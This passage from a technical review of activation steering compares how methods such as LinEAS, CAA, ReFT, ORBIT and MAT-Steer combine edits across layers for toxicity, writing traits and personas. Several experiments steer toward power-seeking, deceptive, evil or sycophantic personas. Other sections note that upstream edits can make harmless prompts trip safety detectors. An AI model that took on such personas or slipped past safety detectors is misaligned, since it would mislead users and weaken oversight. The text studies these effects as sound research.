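More data also narrows the gap. With 1,024 examples of each kind, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 1.07% with Linear-AcT and 0.95% with LinEAS on Gemma2-2B, 1.42% and 1.70% on DeepSeek-7B, 0.95% and 0.90% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 1.65% and 1.52% on Qwen2.5-7B. On TET, LinEAS kept a large lead on Gemma2-2B, with 3.46% against 6.08%, but Linear-AcT was slightly ahead on the other three models. Extra clean examples would make a clean fit more precise but no less out of date, so some of LinEAS's advantage with 32 examples probably comes from coping better with noisy estimates.

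Maiorca reports experiments that used LinEAS and Linear-AcT to remove concepts, such as a style or an object, from the output of an image generator. Both methods reduced the average similarity between the image and the concept's description to 0.18, but LinEAS changed the rest of the picture less. Its edited images had a similarity of 0.66 to the originals, compared with 0.45 for Linear-AcT.

### Contrastive addition at one layer and at every layer

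In the same toxicity experiment, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also tested Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). They added its clean vectors to the residual stream at a strength of 1, either at the middle layer alone or at every layer.

| Model | CAA edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.00% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Middle layer, 32 examples | 4.93% | 14.88 | 51.5% |
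| Gemma2-2B | All layers, 32 examples | 0.80% | 23.52 | 26.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | All layers, 1,024 examples | 0.70% | 16.38 | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 4.30% | 8.49 | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Middle layer, 32 examples | 4.72% | 8.73 | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | All layers, 32 examples | 0.07% | over 1,000 | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | All layers, 1,024 examples | 0.10% | over 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.92% | 10.67 | 74.3% |
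| Qwen2.5-7B | Middle layer, 32 examples | 4.00% | 10.66 | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All layers, 32 examples | 1.20% | 12.83 | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All layers, 1,024 examples | 2.00% | 11.18 | 68.6% |

With 32 examples, the all-layer edit left Gemma2-2B and DeepSeek-7B scoring at about chance on MMLU's four-option questions, so their low toxicity means little.

The error equation predicts this kind of failure for clean vectors in the residual stream. Gemma2-2B has 26 layers. With a gain of 1 and no disturbance, the clean vector would be the same at every layer, and the stack would move activations 26 times as far as necessary. But the total strength also rises with the number of layers, and 26 unrelated vectors of the same lengths might do as much damage. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing the full stack with a version scaled down to the same total displacement as a single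 vector, and with a version refitted layer by layer.

The results with 1,024 examples suggest that noise in the vectors is a further cause. Increasing the data from 32 examples to 1,024 raised Gemma2-2B's MMLU score from 27% to 46% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 49% to 69%, with the same number of layers and the same strength setting. Vectors computed from 32 examples pick up accidental differences in topic and wording, and an all-layer stack adds this noise at every layer. Maiorca notes that CAA is designed for paired examples, which would cancel many of these differences, and that the toxicity data has no pairs. DeepSeek-7B did not recover with more data, so noise can't explain its failure.

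Editing every layer of a protein model caused a similar loss of control. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to steer ProGen2, which generates protein sequences, along a direction associated with toxic proteins. Adding the direction and removing it should have opposite effects, but at every layer together, both sharply reduced measured toxicity, which suggests that the edits disturbed the model in general. When layers were edited one at a time, only layers 26 and 27 responded in the expected directions.

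Editing a single layer also has problems. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model toward happiness at one layer and tracked the effect with linear classifiers at later layers. The effect disappeared after a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour, but steering a range of layers made it last to the output. The middle layer may also be a poor choice. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer for CAA varies between inputs and is on average 3.8 layers from a fixed choice in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Choosing the best layer for each input made steering 55% more effective on average. The toxicity experiment therefore compares a weak single-layer edit with a destructive all-layer one and leaves out the useful options in between, which edit several layers but not all of them.

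### Sparsity as a limit on the edit

Joint fitting also lets a developer penalise the size of the whole set of edits. LinEAS can add the following penalty to its loss, multiplied by an overall weight γ:

R = λ₁ Σ_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖b_ℓ‖₁) + λ_G Σ_ℓ √d_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖b_ℓ‖₂).

A slope of 1 and a constant of 0 leave a coordinate unchanged. The first sum adds the absolute differences from these values and tends to remove edits to individual coordinates. The second treats each layer's slopes or constants as one group and tends to remove edits to entire layers. The factor √d_ℓ adjusts for the number of coordinates. After each training step, the method moves the parameters toward their no-edit values and sets small differences to exactly zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.05, the first penalty turns a constant of 0.03 into 0 and one of 0.20 into 0.15.

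On Qwen2.5-7B, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues cut the number of edited coordinates to about 1% of the total, and toxicity still fell almost as much. Perplexity and MMLU both improved. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 gradually damaged the model, so a jointly fitted edit can also be too strong.

Sparse edits should change the inputs to later components less, but they do not guarantee a small downstream shift. The next layer mixes coordinates, so a change to a few of them can spread to all the others. The researchers measured toxicity and capability rather than the shift that reached later layers.

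### Combining two separately trained concepts

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also tested whether two separately fitted sets of edits work together. For each of five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), they fitted edits that moved 50 generic sentences toward 50 sentences about the concept. They then applied the edits for two concepts to Gemma2-2B, one after the other at each layer, and generated 200 continuations of "Once upon a time". Another language model judged which concepts appeared.

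| | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept's edits, that concept appears | 0.82 | 0.73 | – |
| Two concepts' edits, a given concept appears | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Two concepts' edits, both appear | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The researchers tested prompting by asking the unedited model to include both concepts. The LinEAS figure is 0.73 without a sparsity penalty and 0.19 with both penalties. Without them, both concepts appeared with probability 0.16.

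Linear-AcT worked better for single concepts but almost never produced two in the same text. The judge found both fishing and elephants in 25 of the LinEAS texts and in 2 of the 200 Linear-AcT texts, and those 2 were barely grammatical.

The researchers had trained the two sets of LinEAS edits separately, so this was not a test of joint fitting for two concepts. Each set took account of its own effects across layers but had never received activations altered by the other. At a single layer, applying one edit after another gives

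T₂(T₁(z)) = ω₂ ⊙ ω₁ ⊙ z + ω₂ ⊙ b₁ + b₂.

If the second edit has a slope of 0.5 in some coordinate, it halves the constant that the first edit added there. Sparse edits avoid this where they change different coordinates, which may be why the penalties helped. But strong penalties led LinEAS to choose many of the same layers for different concepts, so the edits could still interfere.

LinEAS may combine concepts better partly because its edits are gentler, as its lower score on single concepts suggests. A comparison with Linear-AcT, weakened until it also scored 0.73 on single concepts, would test this. Even with LinEAS, each concept was less likely to appear when the other did. Both appeared in 19% of texts, compared with about 27% if they had appeared independently with probability 0.52 each. Maiorca's later account omits the two-concept test.

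### Representation finetuning

Representation finetuning (ReFT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also trains edits at several layers together. Its standard edit is

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The matrix R picks out a few directions in the activation h, and the edit replaces its values along those directions with Wh + b. The components of h at right angles to those directions stay the same. Training adjusts R, W and b at all the chosen layers to make the desired output more likely, whereas LinEAS is trained to match activations at intermediate layers.

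ReFT did badly in the toxicity experiment. With 32 examples, it lowered Gemma2-2B's toxicity only to 2.85% and raised its perplexity from 14.79 to 19.93. On DeepSeek-7B, toxicity was 2.25%, about the same as with LinEAS, but perplexity rose from 8.49 to 51.58 and MMLU fell from 48.3% to 35.6%. Lack of data only partly explains these results, because with 1,024 examples toxicity on DeepSeek-7B was 4.83%, higher than without edits. Maiorca points out that ReFT, like CAA, is designed for paired data.

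ReFT has done much better at teaching models tasks. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), it averaged 2.8 points below full fine-tuning on six tasks with Llama-3.1-8B while training about 0.02% as many parameters. LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, matched full fine-tuning. The paper also introduces a trained edit after every transformer block, which beat full fine-tuning by 0.7, 0.8 and 1.9 points on three of the tasks. Edits to the residual stream at every layer therefore need not wreck a model, as CAA's did, if training accounts for their combined effect.

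### Later methods

Joint fitting has to specify what should happen to inputs that need no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues extended LinEAS by training a small classifier at each layer, together with the edits, to set the strength of the edits for each input. When they optimised only the match between source and target, the classifiers learned to apply nearly full strength to everything, which reproduced ordinary LinEAS. They therefore added a second loss that penalises any change to the activations of target examples, so that the edits avoid altering inputs that need no correction.

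The choice of training examples can also matter a lot. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies LinEAS to a Gemma and a Llama model and weights each training example by its estimated influence. On one toxicity measure, this lowered the rate from 9.5% to 1.8% on one model and from 10.1% to 5.2% on the other, with no change in MMLU. Weighted LinEAS came first in three of four evaluations by a language-model judge. On RealToxicityPrompts and TET, however, a weighted version of Activation Transport did best on Gemma, so joint fitting was not always best.

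Methods fitted layer by layer have also greatly reduced toxicity. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues report that PID-AcT, fitted one layer after another, reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity by a factor of up to 8.2, compared with 5.5 for LinEAS. These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the experiments used different set-ups and LinEAS had only 32 examples of each kind.

Skifstad and colleagues plan across layers in another way, using a linear quadratic regulator. This standard tool chooses a sequence of corrections that minimises the total of squared errors and squared edit sizes. The calculation works backward from the last layer, so early corrections reflect their later effects. On a truthfulness test with Llama-3.2-1B, the score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. It was 40.2% without edits, 44.3% with Linear-AcT, 48.2% with PID-AcT and 58.0%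 with their controller. But another PID-based method, S-PID, scored 58.1%, so it is not clear that planning ahead produced the gain.

### Fitting time and later changes

With 32 examples of each kind, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues needed 16 seconds to fit Linear-AcT and 564 seconds to fit LinEAS. Training a small add-on with the toxicity classifier as a reward took 5,940 seconds. Maiorca's updated times for Qwen2.5-7B on one A100 graphics processor are 30 seconds for Linear-AcT and 500 for LinEAS. In the instructions for its published code, *LinEAS* (Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the group reports good results for most image concepts after 50 steps at a higher learning rate, instead of the 1,000 used in the paper.

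One joint fit takes only eight or nine minutes, but a developer has to repeat it whenever the set of edits changes. A new edit at a low layer puts all the edits above it out of date, as in a sequential stack. Joint fitting also makes lower edits depend on higher ones.

In the two-layer example, joint fitting set the edit at layer 1 to 1.1 because layer 2 had no edit. If the developer later adds an edit at layer 2 and fits it on new recordings, the new edit closes the remaining gap of 0.1 there. The edit at layer 1 still overshoots by 0.1, although the overshoot is no longer needed. A new joint fit would change the edits to 1 at layer 1 and 0.2 at layer 2. With sequential fitting, the edit at layer 1 would have been 1 from the start and would still be correct after the developer added one at layer 2.

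A developer who adds a detector after the joint fit can calibrate it on activations from the jointly edited model, but as with any other new component, the calibration lasts only until the next refit. If the detector already exists, the developer could include it in the joint fit by penalising changes to its scores on a fixed set of prompts. The LinEAS loss has no such term, so its edits may match the target activations closely on average and still push some harmless prompts over the detector's threshold.

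## Tests of several steering vectors at once

In the LinEAS test of two concepts, fewer than one text in five contained both. Other experiments that combine vectors for different traits usually find a similar loss. The loss has at least three possible causes, and only one of them involves out-of-date calibration data.

### Overlap, size and upstream shift

Vectors for different traits can point in partly similar or partly opposite directions. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five tones of voice at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between the "concise" and "expert" vectors and 0.46 between the "casual" and "empathetic" vectors. If a developer adds two unit vectors with cosine similarity c at the same layer, the activation moves 1 + c along each vector and √(2 + 2c) in total.

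| Pair | Cosine similarity | Movement along each vector | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Two perpendicular vectors | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.71 |

The vectors in the first pair cancel almost half of each trait's push. Those in the last pair add almost half as much again, so strengths that were safe for each vector alone may be too high when both are applied.

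Even if the vectors don't overlap, their sum may move the activation far enough to damage the text. Adding n perpendicular vectors of length 1 moves it by √n. Averaging them keeps the total small but applies each vector at only 1/n of its usual strength. Vectors also differ in length, so a plain sum would favour some traits over others. In a second set of traits that Ghasemi and colleagues studied, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14.

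Upstream shift is the change that an early edit makes to a later vector's input, so it requires edits at different depths. If the layers in between had the same gain A for every input, adding v₁ early and v₂ late would have the same effect on the rest of the model as adding Av₁ + v₂ at the later layer. The shift would then matter only through the overlap and combined size of Av₁ and v₂, which can differ from those of v₁ and v₂. Real gains depend on the input, so the first edit can also change how later layers respond to the second.

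Running both vectors at the same layer helps to separate these causes. Suppose a developer adds a formality vector at layer 10 and a brevity vector at layer 20, and the brevity score is 80 with the brevity vector alone but 50 with both. The developer then fits a new formality vector at layer 20, adjusts its strength until the text is as formal as before, and runs both vectors there. For any given text, the activations reaching layer 20 are now the same as in the unedited model, so any remaining loss of brevity must come from overlap and size. If the brevity score is now 65, overlap and size account for about 15 of the 30 points lost, and upstream shift may account for the other 15.

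This is only an estimate, because the new formality vector may overlap with the brevity vector more or less than the shift from layer 10 did. For a stricter control, the developer could add the average shift that the layer 10 vector causes at layer 20. This would match the average overlap and size, leaving only the effects of differences between inputs.

Refitting the brevity vector while the formality edit is running would test the calibration data more directly. Both the brief and the long examples would pass through that edit, so, as with TOPOSTEER, any improvement would have to come from the model's nonlinear response. The developer would also need to retune the strength of both versions, because a gain from better strength could otherwise look like a gain from a better direction. None of the experiments below refits a later vector while another trait's vector is running.

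### Five behaviours at neighbouring layers

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots predicted that an edit at layer 10 would weaken a vector at layer 11 by shifting the activations that reach it. To test the effect of such shifts, they steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours, using multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. For each behaviour, they fitted a difference-of-means vector on 500 questions, tuned it on 200 and tested it on about 300.

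The first experiment merged the five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. Its eight versions used either the sum or the mean, included or left out the strengths tuned for each behaviour, and added or subtracted the result. The second experiment put each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, and varied one overall strength from −2 to 2. The score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

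| Behaviour | Separate layer | Merged vector at layer 15 | Vectors at separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia (preferring quick rewards) | 11 | Substantial effect in some versions | About as strong as alone |
| Wealth seeking | 12 | No substantial effect | About as strong as alone |
| Political sycophancy | 13 | No substantial effect | No effect, as when steered alone |
| Agreeableness | 14 | No substantial effect | Weaker, and reversed at low strengths |
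| Anti-immigration views | 15 | Often reversed | Weaker, and only at low strengths |

Steering at separate layers worked better, and the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at overall strengths of −1 and 1. Van der Weij and colleagues conclude that interactions between layers did not substantially weaken steering.

However, the two behaviours that kept their strength were steered at the two lowest layers. The myopia vector had no edits upstream of it and the wealth-seeking vector had one, while the vectors for the two weakened behaviours had three and four. Upstream shift would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how easy the behaviours are to steer, or an overall strength that suited some of them better than others. Reversing the order of the vectors would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers tested only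 one order.

The comparison was also biased towards separate layers. The researchers tried 81 overall strengths for the separate vectors but only eight merged vectors. Averaging five vectors reduces each behaviour's vector to a fifth of its usual strength, and weighting the vectors by their tuned strengths does not restore it. Some merged vectors may have failed because they were too weak in each direction, or because the researchers did not find the right strength.

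### Thirty-six writing traits

Subbiah and colleagues reached a less favourable view of separate layers. They fitted vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone, rhyme and emojis, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They tuned each vector at layer 16 or 20, then combined pairs in four ways:

- **Separate layers:** each vector runs at its own tuned layer and strength. If both have the same layer, the second moves by one layer.
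- **Orthogonalised sum:** the researchers remove the part of the second vector that overlaps with the first, then add both at full strength.
- **Tuned mean:** they multiply each vector by its tuned strength and take the average.
- **Unit-norm mean:** they scale each vector to length 1, take the average and multiply it by a fixed strength, at layer 16 or layer 20.

The table shows the judge's average trait score for the two traits, the change from steering each trait alone, and the coherence score.

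| Model | Method | Trait expression | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Separate layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Orthogonalised sum | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen | Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit-norm mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit-norm mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Separate layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Orthogonalised sum | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
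| Llama | Tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama | Unit-norm mean, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama | Unit-norm mean, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Subbiah and colleagues describe the losses as at least 15%, but the figures are points on the 100-point scale. The smallest loss, 15.7 points, is about 22% of the score for a single trait. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering at separate layers amplifies both traits at once and makes the text incoherent, while steering at a shared layer may let the model balance them.

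The difference in strengths is a simpler explanation. For the unit-norm mean, the researchers set the fixed strength to twice the average vector length at that layer. With two vectors, each trait therefore gets a push of one average vector length, equivalent to a strength of 1. The separate-layer method uses the full tuned strengths, which could be as high as 5.5. The coherent method therefore usually pushed less, so its advantage is weak evidence about the effect of layers.

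The results for more than two traits fit this explanation. In tests with up to four traits on email and summary tasks, the unit-norm mean stayed coherent and became more so as the researchers added traits. Averaging four perpendicular vectors gives each trait half the push it gets in an average of two, and the total movement also falls. The extra coherence came with a large loss of trait expression, since most methods produced little or none with four vectors.

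The orthogonalised sum is the closest thing in the study to a same-layer control, because it also uses full strengths. It was slightly less coherent than separate layers on Qwen and more coherent on Llama. If the scores are independent, the Qwen difference is about the size of its standard error, and the Llama difference is less than twice its own. When two traits had different tuned layers, the researchers used the separate-layer method for the orthogonalised-sum and tuned-mean rows too, which blurs the comparison. These rows can therefore differ from the separate-layer row only for pairs with the same tuned layer. For those pairs, the separate-layer method puts the vectors just one layer apart, so the first shift has little room to change before it reaches the second vector.

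### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree mostly about coherence. Steering at separate layers gave higher trait expression than three of the four alternatives on each of Qwen and Llama. Van der Weij and colleagues had the model choose between two fixed answers, so they could not observe long replies that begin well and then break down. Their check on ordinary text measured single-token predictions. Subbiah and colleagues judged whole replies, in which an odd word becomes part of the input for the words that follow.

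The two studies also compared separate layers with different merged vectors. Van der Weij and colleagues' merged vectors often did almost nothing, while Subbiah and colleagues' was weak but still useful. The models, traits and distances between layers differed as well. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare merged and separate vectors that move activations equally far by the last edited layer, and judge both on long replies.

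Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) made a third comparison in *SYNC*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model toward several personas at once, using either a set of four that included power-seeking and wealth-seeking or a set of three others that included sycophantic. For each persona, they measured how steeply a judge's score, from 1 to 5, rose with steering strength. Some vectors were differences of means and others were trained. Steering at fixed separate layers beat steering with one averaged vector in 11 of 14 cases on Llama but only 6 of 14 on Mistral.

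Averaging explains part of the advantage of separate layers on Llama. Averaging four perpendicular vectors applies each at a quarter of its strength, so each persona's score should rise about a quarter as steeply even without interference. For three of the four difference-of-means vectors in the first group, separate layers gave slopes about 3 to 8 times those from averaging. The fourth had a slope of almost zero when averaged. The tests did not measure coherence, so the steeper slopes may also have come with less coherent text.

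One case on Mistral looks more like upstream shift. With the trained vectors, the edits for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic personas were at layers 1, 2 and 13. Moving from the averaged vector to separate layers raised the slope for evil slightly, from 0.074 to 0.092, but turned the other two negative, from 0.515 to −0.462 and from 0.358 to −0.073. With difference-of-means vectors at layers 10, 11 and 13, separate layers improved all three slopes. The very early edits may have disturbed the later ones, or they may have damaged the text in general. The trained vectors were also tested under different conditions from those used in training, which, according to the paper, applied an edit at every layer, while the test used only one layer per persona.

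Wicaksana and colleagues propose a method that chooses each persona's layer again at every token. It compares recent activations with each persona's vector and picks the layer where the similarity has risen most relative to the other personas. It also adds the average of all the vectors at every layer while the model reads the prompt. The method had the steepest slope in 21 of 28 cases and a statistically significant lead over both alternatives in 15.

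Most of the gain, however, came from steering during the prompt. In tests on the first group of personas, steering during the prompt produced a significant improvement in three of four combinations of model and vector type, while varying the choice of layer did so in one. The method chooses the layer using live activations, which include any changes caused by earlier edits, but it still adds the vectors fitted on the clean model.

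### Language, length and format

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, argue that earlier failures came from poor choices of layer and strength. They conclude that simply adding the vectors works when each attribute has its own suitable layer and strength. Their experiment combining language and conciseness is a demanding test of this idea because the two edits are far apart.

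The language vector is the difference between the mean activations for sentences in two languages. To get the conciseness vector, the researchers compared 540 prompts with versions that also asked for a short answer. They scaled every vector to length 1 and chose the layers and strengths by testing one attribute at a time.

| Model | Language layer | Language strength | Conciseness layer | Conciseness strength |
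|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 40 | 22 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 80 | 28 | 80 |

Each combined score was the harmonic mean of three measures, so it was low if any one of them was low: how often the reply was in the target language, how much shorter it was than the baseline, and how relevant and coherent a judge found it. The pair of vectors generally scored below a prompt that asked for a short answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores for most languages, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst. Adding the vectors can therefore steer language and length together, but not as reliably as the general conclusion implies.

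Kang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to overlap between the language and conciseness vectors. The two were nearly perpendicular at most depths but had a slight positive similarity in later layers, especially for languages that need more tokens. This explanation compares the vectors at the same depth, but in the experiment the language edit acts eight to twenty layers before the conciseness edit. The relevant comparison is therefore between the conciseness vector and the language shift when it reaches that vector's layer. Even if the two vectors are perpendicular at layer 14, a language shift added at layer 6 may not be perpendicular to the conciseness vector by the time it reaches layer 14.

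The length measure may also create an apparent loss because it counts tokens. A reply in a language that needs more tokens can score as less concise even if it has no more content than the English version. The relevance judge, by contrast, is lenient about language errors. The paper lists as a success one short German answer about vaccines that uses the wrong gender for two common nouns.

The researchers did not run both vectors at one layer, so their results can't separate the effects of overlap and size from the effect of upstream shift. It would also be useful to steer for conciseness on prompts already in German, with no language edit. If that worked well but the combination did not, the German content would be an unlikely cause of the failure, and the artificial language shift would be a more likely one.

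*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports success in steering for two instructions at once, one for format and one for length. Each vector is the difference between mean activations on requests with and without an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. Used alone, the format vectors raised the share of replies that followed the format instruction from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt omitted it.

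Their format edits may cope with upstream shift better than fixed vectors do. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, x the current activation, and z̄ the average value of x·u on prompts with the instruction, the edit adds cu, where

c = z̄ − x·u.

For example, if z̄ is 5 and the activation has a value of 2 along u, the edit adds 3. If an earlier edit has already raised the value to 4, this one adds only 1, so it doesn't overshoot along u. But u and z̄ come from clean activations, and the edit would not correct a harmful shift in any other direction. The length vectors used fixed strengths, so they could overshoot.

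Stolfo and colleagues placed the two vectors at different layers, so the success shows that upstream shift does not always ruin a combination. This is only limited evidence for a general rule. Kang and colleagues describe the test as a side experiment with one model and a small set of prompts. Format and length are also easy to satisfy together, while some of the writing traits in the larger study conflict, such as short punchy sentences and long flowing ones.

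### ORBIT: one rotation for all the traits

ORBIT is meant to prevent overlapping vectors from cancelling or reinforcing each other. It builds one shared subspace from all the traits' directions and makes a single rotation within it. Its name refers to orthogonal subspace rotation, but it doesn't give each trait a separate orthogonal subspace.

The method splits each activation h into a part h_in inside the subspace and a part h_⊥ at right angles to it. For each trait k, it calculates how far the activation lies along the trait's direction b_k and opens a gate only if the value is negative:

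g_k = max(0, −h·b_k).

It then adds up the open traits' directions, weighted by their gates, and scales the sum to length 1 to get a target direction t. The edited activation is

h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_⊥.

The part inside the subspace rotates to point along t and keeps its length. If that part is (3, 4) and t is (1, 0), it becomes (5, 0). ORBIT applies this rotation twice in every layer. It can also add a small vector, called a boost, whose size depends on the gates.

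Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on a benchmark of five tones and on five personality traits, such as empathy and deception. A judge rated expression from 0 to 10. The table compares ORBIT with a sum of CAA vectors at one layer, averaged over all combinations of two or three traits.

| Model and benchmark | Two traits: unedited | CAA | ORBIT | Three traits: unedited | CAA | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
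| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, personality | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 5.07 | 6.00 | 6.44 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, personality | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, personality | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

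The gains on personality traits were large, and the two methods had about the same coherence, at 84 to 90 out of 100. The gains on tones were small, and CAA scored slightly higher on two of the models with three tones.

Results are less impressive for conciseness and expertise, the pair with a cosine similarity of −0.45. ORBIT raised conciseness from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69, while averaging two separate rotations gave 6.13 and 7.69. Every score is a rounded multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test used only 16 prompts, so the difference between the two methods may be noise. By contrast, ORBIT was the only method that clearly raised both empathy and sycophancy.

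The boost also accounts for much of the improvement. In a test of all pairs of personality traits on Qwen, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with the rotation alone and 3.51 with the standard boost. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but cut coherence from 82 to 57. The rotation avoids the growth in size caused by summing vectors, but on these traits it has a fairly small effect without an added vector, and that vector can still be too large.

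ORBIT deals with upstream shift only in part. It computes its gates from the live activation, so if an earlier edit has already turned an activation toward a trait, a later layer makes no further edit for that trait. The directions, however, come from clean activations at every layer. If only one trait's gate is open, the formula turns h_in completely toward that trait, whether the gate is 0.01 or 10. An upstream shift that moves a gate's input from slightly above zero to slightly below it can therefore trigger a full rotation. Ghasemi and colleagues did not compare clean directions with refitted ones, so the effect of using clean directions on edited activations is unknown.

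### MAT-Steer: gates and perpendicular vectors

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train vectors for several attributes together. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes an activation a to

a + Σ_t G_t(a)θ_t.

Here θ_t is the vector for attribute t, and G_t(a) is a trained gate between 0 and 1 that sets that vector's strength for each token. After the edit, the method restores the activation's original length, which limits the problem of excessive size.

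Training brings the edited activations of bad examples closer to the activations of good ones. It also penalises open gates on good examples, too many open gates on bad ones, and overlap between vectors. The overlap penalty is the squared cosine similarity, so a pair with a similarity of 0.46 adds 0.21 each time it appears in the sum, and a perpendicular pair adds nothing.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. The best earlier steering method for each test reached 58.6%, 54.7% and 58.1%. MAT-Steer also beat the strongest steering baseline in 55.8% of judged comparisons of longer answers. In tests that removed parts of the method, the penalty on open gates mattered most. Steering fewer tokens may therefore help more than making the vectors perpendicular.

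The gains did not carry over to a test by Ghasemi and colleagues. On pairs of personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised the average score only from 1.42 to 1.51, while ORBIT raised it to 3.08. The developers of a rival method may not have found the best settings for MAT-Steer, but the result suggests that it does not work well for every kind of trait.

All of MAT-Steer's vectors act at one layer, so joint training addresses the overlap between them and has no shift from lower-layer edits to correct. If a developer later adds an edit at a lower layer, it can open or close the gates, which are small linear detectors, on the wrong tokens. The vectors would still be perpendicular, but their strengths would be wrong. The developer could retrain the gates and vectors with the lower-layer edit active, without changing the method.

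### Steering tokens: moving control to the input

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* uses artificial input tokens instead of edits to the model's layers. It trains one token for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts the token until the model makes the same predictions with the token in its prompt as it does with a written instruction instead.

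Another token represents the idea of combining behaviours. The researchers trained it on pairs of behaviours while keeping the behaviour tokens fixed, and penalised similarity to those tokens. They then tested it on pairs that included behaviours not used in this training, and on sets of three. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every requirement.

| Method | Pairs with new behaviours | Sets of three with new behaviours |
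|---|---|---|
| Sum of CAA vectors at layer 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens alone | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour tokens and combining token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| All tokens plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

Tokens scored about 5 percentage points higher than instructions on this model, but not on every model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tokens satisfied 67.0% of the new pairs, instructions satisfied 67.8%, and the two together satisfied 76.3%.

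Upstream shift cannot have caused the failure of the CAA vectors, because they all acted at one layer. At a strength of 3, the replies scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, which suggests the vectors were too large, although vectors of this kind are also poor at enforcing exact requirements such as word counts. If a stack of vectors spread over several layers failed in a similar way, it would be easy to blame upstream shift.

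With steering tokens, no edit depends on activations recorded before an earlier edit was applied. The combining token is trained with the behaviour tokens in place, much as a refitted edit is fitted with the earlier edits in place. But the tokens still change activations at every layer, so a detector or another steering vector fitted on prompts without them may need recalibration.

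## Evidence on detectors and switches placed after an edit

Researchers could directly test how an upstream edit affects a detector by fitting the detector on clean activations, running the same texts through the model with and without the edit, and comparing false alarms, missed attacks and AUROC. Few such tests have been published. The closest studies track how an edit changes a classifier's readings, fit new classifiers to edited activations, or measure whether a switch that controls an edit improves the output.

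### Readings after an edit

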